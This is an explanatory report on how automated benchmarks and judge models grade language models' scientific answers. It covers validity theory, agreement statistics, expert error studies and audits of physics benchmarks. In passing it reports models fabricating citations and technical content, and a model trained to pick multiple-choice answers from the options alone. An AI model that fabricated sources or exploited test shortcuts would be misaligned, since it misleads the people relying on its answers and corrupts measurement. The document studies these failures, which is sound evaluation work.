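# How well automated benchmarks judge language models' answers to scientific questions

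## What an automated benchmark is and what makes its scores valid

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a procedure for scoring language models' answers without an expert reading each one. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Benchmarks for science range from multiple-choice tests in physics, chemistry and biology to tasks that ask for a literature review. People usually write the questions, and they decide what counts as a good answer before the model responds and a program scores the response.

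*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the automated benchmark to speech recognition and machine translation research in the mid-1980s, when IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted a common arrangement. Competitors worked on the same task with public data, and a referee scored their entries automatically. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could then test an idea every hour.

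### One physics problem, from question to ranking

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that OpenAI built with olympiad medallists and working scientists. One of its physics problems concerns two point masses a distance R apart, in a coordinate system that rotates about their common centre of mass. α is the second mass's share of the total. The task is to find the point on the negative x-axis where a third mass would stay at rest, ignoring powers of α above the first. The question is closed-ended, meaning it has one definite, checkable answer. The reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct, is x = −R(1 + 5α/12).

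The model under test writes a solution that ends in an expression, and a grader then assigns the score. Some benchmarks use a simple matching rule as the grader, but this one uses a judge model, a language model instructed to score other models' answers. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the attempted answer and the reference answer and told it to decide whether the two were equivalent. An answer of −R − 5αR/12 should pass because it is the reference answer in another form, although a program comparing characters would reject it. An answer of −R(1 − 5α/12) should fail, even if the only mistake was a sign error on the last line.

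Human examiners would treat that last case differently. *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark of recent olympiad papers, follows olympiad marking. It gives credit for a correct setup even when the final value is wrong, and may give little credit for a correct-looking result that the derivation does not support. Final-answer scoring can do neither, because it does not assess the setup or the derivation.

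A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Language models can answer the same question differently on each attempt, so Wang and colleagues averaged over 20 independent trials. A model that solves the problem in 15 of them earns 0.75 for it, and the mean over all the questions is the model's score. The scores then give a ranking. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 77% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed with 76%. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

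That ranking is fragile. The published olympiad set has 100 questions, so one percentage point amounts to one question. The order of the top two models also depended partly on the reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at extra-high reasoning effort and the other reasoning models at high effort, and GPT-5.2 scored as little as 67.5% when it used less computation on each answer.

### A literature question

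Suppose a computer scientist wants to know which methods exist for shrinking a language model and how they compare. Many different good answers are possible, each several paragraphs long, so no single expression can serve as the answer key. ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark of 100 real computer science queries that call for such long answers. According to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), its metrics include the share of necessary points that an answer covers and the share of its paragraphs that directly address the question.

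The necessary points come from a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge model checks one by one. In *AstaBench* (2025), the larger suite that includes ScholarQA-CS2, each point earns up to 2 marks, with 1 for a partial match, and points critical to the answer weigh twice as much as those that are only valuable. For example, an answer might earn 2, 2 and 1 on three critical points, and 2 and 0 on two valuable ones. Its weighted total is 2 × (2 + 2 + 1) + (2 + 0) = 12 out of a possible 16, so it scores 0.75.

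The physics problem also produced a 0.75, but that number measured how often the result was correct. The 0.75 for the literature question measures how much of a list the answer covered, and somebody had to decide what went on the list and how much each item was worth. In ScholarQA-CS2 a program also generates the rubrics, so the benchmark's makers had to check separately whether its rankings agree with those of expert annotators.

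*FrontierScience* has a second set of questions, made up of research subtasks, that lies between these cases. An expert wrote a ten-point rubric for each subtask, and an answer succeeds if it earns at least seven points. GPT-5.2 succeeded 25% of the time. The makers chose the pass mark of seven, so the drop from 77% does not measure how much harder research is than olympiad physics.

### Why a program does the marking

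The main reason to automate marking is the volume of answers. Wang and colleagues tested nine models and ran each research question 30 times, which comes to 1,800 long answers per model for the 60 published questions. At ten minutes an answer, one expert would need 300 hours to mark a single model's work. The expert would also have to know the field of each question, and the questions range from plasma physics to the chemistry of phthalocyanine dyes.

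Official guidance gives similar reasons for using automated benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which ten governments and blocs cooperate on testing AI, adds in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automated scoring makes it easier to apply similar tests to different models. A stored prompt and a fixed version of a judge model can stay the same from one year to the next, unlike a panel of scientists, though the judge model's scores may still vary somewhat between runs.

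A consistent grader can still make the same mistake every time. The network also warns that once evaluators have decided to automate, they tend to drift towards measuring what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know. In a small example of this, the olympiad set in *FrontierScience* contains less biology than physics or chemistry because, as Wang and colleagues explain, biology questions less often resolve to a number or an expression that a grader can verify. The network therefore asks evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

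### Validity, from psychology to AI

Psychologists had to justify test scores long before computer scientists did. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence should support a test before it is published. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, explained the distinctions that most later writers on the subject have used.

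Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a block-arranging test for job applicants, which matters to an employer only because the scores may predict something else the employer cares about. The criterion can also be a more laborious measurement made at the same time, such as the dictation test that a multiple-choice spelling test replaces. Automated grading is the same kind of substitute. For scientific answers, the obvious criteria are an expert's verdict on the same answer and, less directly, whether the model helps anyone do research.

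A benchmark has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the field they are supposed to cover. The question writers for *FrontierScience* reworked or dropped problems that OpenAI's internal models had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to make a hard test, but it favors problems that were hard for those particular models, so the score would be a poor measure of the share of olympiad-level science that a model can do. Wang and colleagues themselves expect this selection to disadvantage OpenAI's models relative to others.

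Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It matters when that quality is abstract, like anxiety or scientific reasoning, and there is no outside criterion to check the scores against. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, and have almost no relation to career goals or social class.

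The physics problem above raises the same doubt. Its solution is the Lagrange point L3, a standard result in celestial mechanics, so a model could get full marks by either deriving the expression or recalling it. Wang and colleagues required new problems but let writers start from known ideas. Success on variants whose answers are in no textbook would be better evidence that the score reflects reasoning.

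The expert's verdict is open to question. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Different observers then got the same readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and physicists developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. By then the thermometer had replaced the human sense it was first checked against. An automated grader could in principle replace expert judgment in the same way, but it would need comparable evidence, and agreement with experts is only the start of it.

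The validity of a score also depends on what someone concludes from it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result supports fairly well the claim that the system can probably answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but it hardly supports at all the claim that the system reasons like a human expert. A benchmark that fails as a measure of "reasoning" may still be good evidence for a narrower claim.

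### Can any set of questions stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot measure general ability as they claim to, because any dataset is finite and particular people put it together in a particular setting. Adding more tasks would not fix this. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book, which also gave their paper its title. In the book, Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is devoted to carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

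Their evidence is how researchers assembled two famous collections. GLUE, a set of language tasks, was meant to test general language understanding. Its makers gathered about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and data format, without a guiding theory of what understanding consists of. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from an existing dictionary database, and 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, against about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but tie each one to a concrete, well-defined task, and use error analysis and systematically designed test items for the broader questions.

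For content validity, this argument is hard to answer, and science is a clear case because nobody has a list of all scientific questions to sample from. But the argument does not settle criterion validity, because a test can predict performance on work it does not sample. A block test, for example, may predict who will do factory work well. A narrow physics benchmark might similarly predict which model a physicist would find useful, but only data on that outcome can show whether it does. Salaudeen and colleagues note some encouraging precedents in machine learning, where methods that improved results across several benchmarks also tended to do better on new tasks, but they add that benchmark results do not always carry over to reliable real-world performance.

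### What benchmark makers do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how much attention benchmark makers pay to such questions. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a first screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used, and how it scored them.

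Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a reference answer was by far the most common scoring method, with 81.3% using it at least in part and 40.7% using it alone. Judge models appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%.

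Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the other 84% cannot directly tell a real lead from luck. Better tools are available. In a 2026 report, NIST tried out statistical models on 22 language models and three benchmarks to estimate how difficult each question is and how well a language model would do on the wider pool of questions the benchmark represents.

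The review covers all subjects, not science alone, and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as *FrontierScience*. Coding the articles also required judgement. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a gap as wide as the one between 16.0% and full use of statistics would remain even if reviewers disagreed about many articles.

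### Do benchmarks share a common ability?

Researchers can also test construct validity by correlating scores across benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography benchmark, for example (discriminant validity). If all the scores correlate equally, they give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

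Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this idea to 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark named BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as they change places. The starting point is the latent factor model that psychologists use for intelligence tests:

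x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on the 19 tasks, and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, or factors. The table L shows how strongly each task depends on each factor, and e lists the errors specific to individual tasks. Only the scores are measured, and the rest is estimated from how the scores rise and fall together.

In the plain version of the statistical model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspects that it reflects the size of the language model instead. Bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and size alone could account for just under half of the variation in this factor. Kearns then rescaled the scores to fit the S-shaped curve along which accuracy usually rises with size, and added size to the equations explicitly.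 After these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

Kearns takes this as proof that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but the thesis's own figures support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling alone, with no information about size, gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling was the main reason the general factor broke up. The apparent number of abilities therefore depends on how one assumes accuracy grows. The revised model also predicted scores on left-out tasks somewhat better than an existing method, with an average squared error of 1.156 against 1.473, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the 19 tasks required a long answer.

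Two science benchmarks may rank models in nearly the same order simply because large models beat small ones on both, so similar rankings are weak evidence that either benchmark measures scientific reasoning.

### How to measure agreement

Checking a grader against experts requires a number for how well they agree. Percentage agreement, the simplest, is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It can flatter them when most answers deserve the same verdict anyway. Suppose that an expert and a judge model each mark 100 answers, with this result:

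| | Judge model passes | Judge model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Expert fails** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100. But two graders who each passed 80% of the answers at random would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually fill:

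kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had passed only half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rates. Bean and colleagues used a variant, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which ignores the pass rates and assumes that graders choosing by chance would pick every option equally often. For the table above, this variant would also be 0.6.

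Kendall's tau-b compares two rankings, such as an expert's and a judge model's ordering of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. The result runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If two rankings of four systems differ in the order of only one of the six pairs, tau-b is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

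Agreement between the grader and the expert can also differ by level. Instance-level agreement is whether they give the same verdict on a single answer, and system-level agreement is whether their average scores show the same models to be better overall. System-level agreement can be high even when many single verdicts are wrong, provided that the errors fall about equally on every model.

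## What scientists look for when they judge an answer

Researchers usually check an automated grader against experts' verdicts, so it matters what experts notice in an answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge answers about their own papers. The team, from the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center, catalogued the errors the scientists found and looked for others they had missed.

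### How the study worked

The team built the question-answering system that produced the answers. For each question, a search program picked out up to 60 relevant sentences from the papers, and the language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote an answer from them. The team instructed the model to use only those sentences, cite its sources and admit when it lacked the information. Mixtral is a small open model that an institution can run on its own computers, and the team could inspect each step to see whether the search or the model had caused an error. It is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the number of errors it made is a poor guide to current systems. The kinds of error, and which of them scientists notice, should stay relevant for longer.

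In the first phase, two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers, on aeroacoustics (the study of noise from moving air) and on testing materials without damaging them. They commented on every answer. The two scientists and a developer of language models then labelled the problems, and the whole team sorted the labels into categories.

In the second phase, ten other Langley scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. Each scientist reviewed the answers twice in a two-hour session, an average of ten minutes per answer for both readings. They first read the answers and said aloud what was wrong with them, without having seen the categories. They then judged the answers with a checklist of 31 questions, such as whether the acronyms were correct and whether the tables cited in an answer existed.

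### Seven categories of error

The finished schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories, and one answer can show several of them.

| Category | Error patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect answer** | Completely incorrect; partially incorrect; superfluous content | An answer gave differences of up to 16% between a simulation and an experiment, but the paper's range was 1% to 14% |
| **Hallucination** | Plausible but invented information, such as terms, numbers, equations, page numbers or citation details | An answer cited page 13 of a 10-page article |
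| **Incomplete answer** | Major omissions; missing details; failure to connect text with tables and figures | An account of how engineers tested a microphone array left out the main test |
| **Question interpretation** | Misunderstanding the question; answering a different one | Asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described their properties and uses |
| **Synthesis** | Failure to link information to the right document; confused chronology; disjointed response; mixing up sources | An answer about four papers referred to "all three papers" |
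| **Formatting** | Verbosity; wrong notation; poor language; inconsistent referencing | An answer used the symbol pₓ where the paper had pₐ(x, t) |
| **System failure** | Limits of the model; failed retrieval; badly organised data | The model replied that a paper did not state the microphone design, which was the paper's whole subject |

One hallucination could lead to others in the same answer. One scientist asked about "BVI noise", meaning blade-vortex interaction noise, which arises when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The model expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and then discussed the wrong type of sound source. The explanation was fluent and self-consistent, so a reader from another field might have believed it.

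The microphone answer, by contrast, was accurate but incomplete. It gave the place and year of a test and reported that only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. But it left out the main early test, which had taught the engineers most of what they learned about improving the array. A grader that only checked each sentence against the paper would pass this answer, because finding an omission requires knowing what the answer should have contained. Martin-Boyle and colleagues therefore separated incorrect answers from incomplete ones.

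The ten scientists had an unusual advantage because they had written the papers. One worried that readers who hadn't read the paper closely would never realise an answer had skipped an important section. Experts who judge answers about other people's work, as most benchmark graders do, would probably miss more omissions than these ten did.

### How the developer's labels differed

In the first phase the scientists and the developer used 49 labels. Both used 20 of them, only the developer used 14, and only the scientists used 15. The developer's own labels mostly concerned how the model had handled the document, for example whether it had missed a table, got an equation wrong or put information from one part of a paper in another. The scientists paid more attention to the quality of the scholarship and its effect on a reader. They labelled answers vague, inconsistent or misleading, and they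 also praised accuracy and thoroughness, where the developer just wrote "no issues". For the microphone answer, both saw that crucial information was missing, but only the scientist recognised that the sequence of tests was wrong.

This comparison involved only one developer, who labelled the scientists' written comments. It shows how a developer classifies problems that experts have already described. Without those comments, the developer might have found fewer problems.

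The team later dropped "misleading" from the schema because many kinds of error can mislead. This made the categories tidier but removed the scientists' most direct judgement of harm. A wrong symbol and a missed central finding now each count as one error pattern, so anyone who builds a benchmark on the schema would have to decide how much worse the second is.

### How scientists test a system

The ten scientists treated the task as a test of the system. Several mixed easy questions with hard ones, and one wrote deliberately misleading questions to see whether the model would go along with them. They compared the answers with their papers and were strict about numbers, figures and equations. They sometimes changed their minds, for instance when they decided a question had been ambiguous and the model's reading of it was reasonable.

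The scientists also valued honesty about what the model could not do. One praised it for saying that it could not read a figure instead of making up numbers. The pass/fail scoring described earlier gives zero to both a wrong answer and an "I don't know", but most of these scientists clearly preferred an "I don't know".

Astronomers in a separate study behaved similarly. *From Queries to Criteria* (Hyk, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature chatbot that ran on the Space Telescope Science Institute's internal messaging system for four weeks in 2024. The researchers collected 368 queries and interviewed 11 of the users. Nine of the 11 had asked about things they already knew, usually in their own specialty. Some asked trick questions, and one checked whether the bot would treat an April Fools' paper about the star Wolf 359 as genuine.

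The interviews produced five criteria: correctness, suitable hedging, specificity, a correct reading of the question, and broader impact, such as whether the tool saves time. Three of these closely match categories in the Langley schema. The astronomers wanted relevant citations that the bot summarised accurately, and they disliked answers that were true but generic. "I'm pretty sure this answer is accurate, but doesn't really tell you anything," said one. They also disliked overconfidence, but bare refusals frustrated them because they could not tell whether the question was off-topic or the database lacked the information. The two groups arrived at similar standards with different systems and subjects, though both were volunteers at American space research centres and cannot represent all scientists.

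Scientists who share these standards can still disagree about a particular answer. At Langley, some scientists wanted full technical detail, while others complained that the same amount was verbose.

### How errors varied with the question

Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted the 188 questions from both phases into 11 types. Only 38 questions asked for technical details, a calculation or confirmation of a fact, the types that closed-ended benchmarks cover most easily. Far more asked the model to criticise a study's assumptions, compare methods, explain practical uses or place the work in context.

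These more demanding questions produced the most errors, and the team concludes that such systems struggle most with them. But they were also among the most common types, with 24 to 29 questions each, so their number explains part of the difference. Questions about practical uses did lead to more errors than an equal number of requests for technical details, which gives the conclusion some support.

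The mix of errors is more informative than the totals. In answers about methods, 33% of the errors were incorrect answers and 26% were incomplete ones. When scientists asked how a study had been carried out, 44% of the errors were omissions and 33% were failures of synthesis, probably because papers spread the steps of a procedure across several sections. Hallucinations made up 15% of the errors when the model had to evaluate research critically. For numerical questions, 30% of the errors were system failures, but there were only five such questions, so that figure could easily change with a larger sample.

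### What the experts overlooked

When they read freely, all ten scientists found omissions and answers that misinterpreted their papers. Six noticed invented information in general, but no more than three noticed any one kind of it.

The checklist made the clearest difference for citation details, such as authors, titles and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of papers). Without it, only one scientist reported fabricated details, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues mention a scientist who noticed them by chance because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight scientists reported them according to the table of results, though the text names only five, which would still be a large increase.

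The table below compares how many scientists raised an error with the team's view of whether a program could detect it.

| Error | Scientists, unaided | Scientists, with checklist | Could a program detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 | Partly |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 | Partly |
| Wrong notation | 1 | 1 | Partly |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 | Difficult |
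| Misunderstood question | 8 | 1 | Difficult |
| Disjointed response | 8 | 1 | Difficult |
| Invented technical content | 3 | Not on the checklist | Difficult |

The scientists were good at finding several kinds of error that are hard to detect automatically, but they often missed errors that a program could find by looking up the facts. Invented technical content is a worrying exception because few scientists raised it and a program would also struggle to detect it. One answer sounded expert but said that a diffractive optic works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, omitting diffraction, the principle the device is named after.

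These numbers count scientists rather than errors. Nobody established how many errors of each kind the 120 answers contained, so the share that experts miss is unknown. The study also had no comparison group that reread the answers without a checklist, and rereading alone might have helped. But the second reading added little for most other kinds of error, so the checklist is the more likely reason for the jump in the number of scientists who found citation errors.

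The checklist had gaps. Free reading in the second phase turned up invented equations, technical content and outside knowledge, which the checklist didn't cover because they had not come up in the first phase. A benchmark's rubric can have similar gaps. The scientists also found the checklist tiring to use.

This complicates using expert verdicts as the standard for graders. If a program rejects an answer because its DOI is invented, but an expert who hasn't checked the DOI accepts the answer, a meta-evaluation (a study that tests the grader itself) would count the program's correct verdict as a mistake. Explicitly asking experts to check references would avoid this.

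### Fabricated references beyond the study

The finding about citations came from only ten scientists at one institution, but evidence from peer review suggests that it is not peculiar to them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations that the AI-detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The data cover only accepted papers, so they do not show how many fabrications reviewers caught in papers they rejected.

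References that nobody can trace are easy to miss because a paper usually has only a few. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references and found that most of the untraceable ones are spread across many papers, each with a small proportion of them, and that far fewer come from papers full of them.

Stronger models still fabricate references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that they fabricated between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and in every pair the newer model fabricated more references per answer, even where the fabricated share did not rise.

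Web search reduces false references but does not eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems, most of them with web search. They found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses the systems cited did not work and had no copy in the Internet Archive. Most of those addresses probably never existed, though the archive does not cover every page. Newer systems have since overtaken these ten, so current rates may be lower.

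### What a program can check

Checking whether a web page exists is the easiest case. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small link-checking program and let them correct their own answers, which cut the share of dead links to below 1%. Bibliographic references are harder to check because databases are incomplete and formats vary. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five programs on 104 references, 33 of which they had confirmed as problematic. RefChecker caught the most bad references, 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. A benchmark that deducted marks for every warning would penalize many sound answers. However, a person could find nearly all the bad references by checking only the 68 that were flagged, about two thirds of the total.

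A reference can also be real and still not support the claim attached to it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) notes that current tools handle this case unreliably. Numbers are similarly difficult to check. A program can easily see that a figure of 16% appears nowhere in a paper, but if the figure does appear, the program must also work out whether it belongs to the right comparison.

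Martin-Boyle and colleagues believe that main points, synthesis and the meaning of a question are harder still because they need a contextual understanding that current systems lack. But they did not test any judge model on these criteria, and models have improved a great deal since Mixtral, so their sorting is best read as a prediction.

Even when a program finds an error, people may not act on the warning. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits papers and answers into separate claims, then marks the answer's unsupported claims and the papers' claims that the answer omits. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two drafts written by a language model, one with this interface and one with ordinary source links. They trusted the model less with the new interface (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale) but edited the drafts about as much.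 The average similarity to the original draft was 0.75 with the new interface and 0.73 with source links, where 1 means no edits. The researchers had only about 20 minutes for each draft, and the measure counts changed words whether or not the changes fixed anything.

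## Errors in questions, answer keys and answer matching

Automated grading can go wrong even on closed-ended questions, where the grader only has to check whether the model gave the right answer. The question can be ambiguous, the reference answer can be wrong, or the grader can fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. In 2025 and 2026, several teams checked well-known science benchmarks question by question and found enough faults to explain much of the gap between the best models' scores and full marks.

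### How a closed-ended answer gets its mark

In a multiple-choice test, a program picks out the letter that the model chose and compares it with the letter in the answer key.

Numerical answers need a tolerance, because correct calculations can differ in their last digits. A common rule accepts an answer a when it is close enough to the reference answer b:

|a − b| ≤ c + r × |b|

Here c is a fixed margin and r is a margin relative to the size of b. Suppose the reference answer is (5/2) ln 10 metres, about 5.7565, and the model gives 5.76. If c is zero, the model's answer passes with a relative margin of 1% but fails with one of 0.01%, because rounding to two decimals changed the answer by 0.06%.

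To check a formula, a computer algebra program can subtract the model's expression from the reference answer and try to simplify the difference to zero. A correct answer gets no marks if the program can't parse the model's notation or fails to simplify a difference that is zero.

A judge model handles varied notation better. Humanity's Last Exam uses one to grade answers to its 2,500 questions, which come from nearly 1,000 contributors and cover over a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) prints the judge's instructions. The judge must extract the final answer and decide whether it matches the reference answer, allowing a small margin for numbers, without trying to solve the problem or arguing for a different answer. These limits leave less room for the biases that judge models show when they assess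 answers on their own, but the judge will grade against the reference answer even when it is wrong.

### What multiple choice lets through

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone. It scored 41% on new questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test with up to ten options per question, and 34% on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Guessing would give about 10% on either test.

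Some of the model's 41% score on MMLU-Pro is still luck. If the model recognised the right option for a share s of the questions and guessed at random among the ten options on the rest, then s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.41, which makes s about 34%. On the older MMLU, which has four options per question, the model scored 39%, so the same calculation makes s about 19%. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, which made random guesses less likely to succeed but seem to have left more clues to the right answer.

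These figures show what a model could exploit, but a model that also sees the question may not rely on such clues at all. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Options can also help a model that works through the problem. Chandak and colleagues saw models work out an answer, find that it was not among the options, and try again, but a scientist working on a new problem has no list of options to reveal such a mistake.

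### Matching free answers to the key

Their alternative is to hide the options, let the model answer freely, and have a second model judge whether the answer matches the reference. They first tried this on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, because a rule-based program can reliably grade the answers. They measured agreement with the program's grades using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that calculates chance agreement from the two graders' combined pass rate.

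| How the answers were scored | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Judge model (DeepSeek-V3) without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Small model (Qwen3-1.7B) matches answer to reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches answer to reference | 0.98 |

When multiple choice gave the wrong verdict, it was too lenient 85% of the time. Judging each option separately put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but it often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, which the average doesn't show.

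Mathematics questions have clear-cut answers, so the team also graded 800 free answers by hand on each of two other tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The best models at matching answers to a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Judge models without the reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the stronger judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. When the team rescored GPQA-Diamond by matching, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best model (all were from 2025 or earlier) scored 60%. Several models also changed rank.

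Matching only works when a question has a single correct answer and makes clear, without the options, what kind of answer is expected. Filtering for such questions removed more than half of the pool and left a higher share of science and mathematics questions. The team did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

The human graders also worked from the reference answers, since few people could have judged such specialised questions without them. The near-perfect agreement therefore measures only whether graders agreed that an answer matched the reference, and it would have been just as high if some of the reference answers were wrong.

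### An audit of six physics benchmarks

The most detailed check of this kind in physics is *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), by a team led from Yale University with the trading firm Jump Trading. The team began the study because physicists were reporting that the best models helped them with real work, but the same models scored below 50% on several physics benchmarks.

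The team chose six closed-ended benchmarks and used only their text questions. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics consist mainly of exercises and examination-style problems, some at olympiad level or above. Specialists wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and other condensed matter) and CritPt (on research-level physics).

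For the first three and Humanity's Last Exam, the team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and collected the questions for which the original grader had rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students then checked whether each question was well posed and its reference answer correct. If not, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise, they compared the model's answer with the reference and recorded a grader error if the answer was right or a model error if it was wrong. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question in the audited set, whether or not the model had failed it, and fixed the faulty ones where they could.

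The table gives the counts and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after the audit, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% (100) | 90.2% (87) |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% (100) | 94.6% (74) |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% (100) | 92.1% (82) |
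| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% (202) | 78.7% (116) |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% (50) | 87.2% (49) |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% (70) | 87.5% (54) |
| **Total** | **194** | **95** | **19** | | |

Of the 308 errors, the auditors put 63% down to the benchmarks, 31% to the graders and 6% to the model.

#### What the errors looked like

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls sit on a smooth table with a rope around them and a fourth ball on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows, but PHYBench's grader, which measures how many edits separate two formulas, gave the model's answer zero.

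Such failures can distort comparisons between models. On PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6 Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. After the audit, both scored about 90%, so the 20-point lead probably came more from how each model writes its formulas than from a difference in physics ability.

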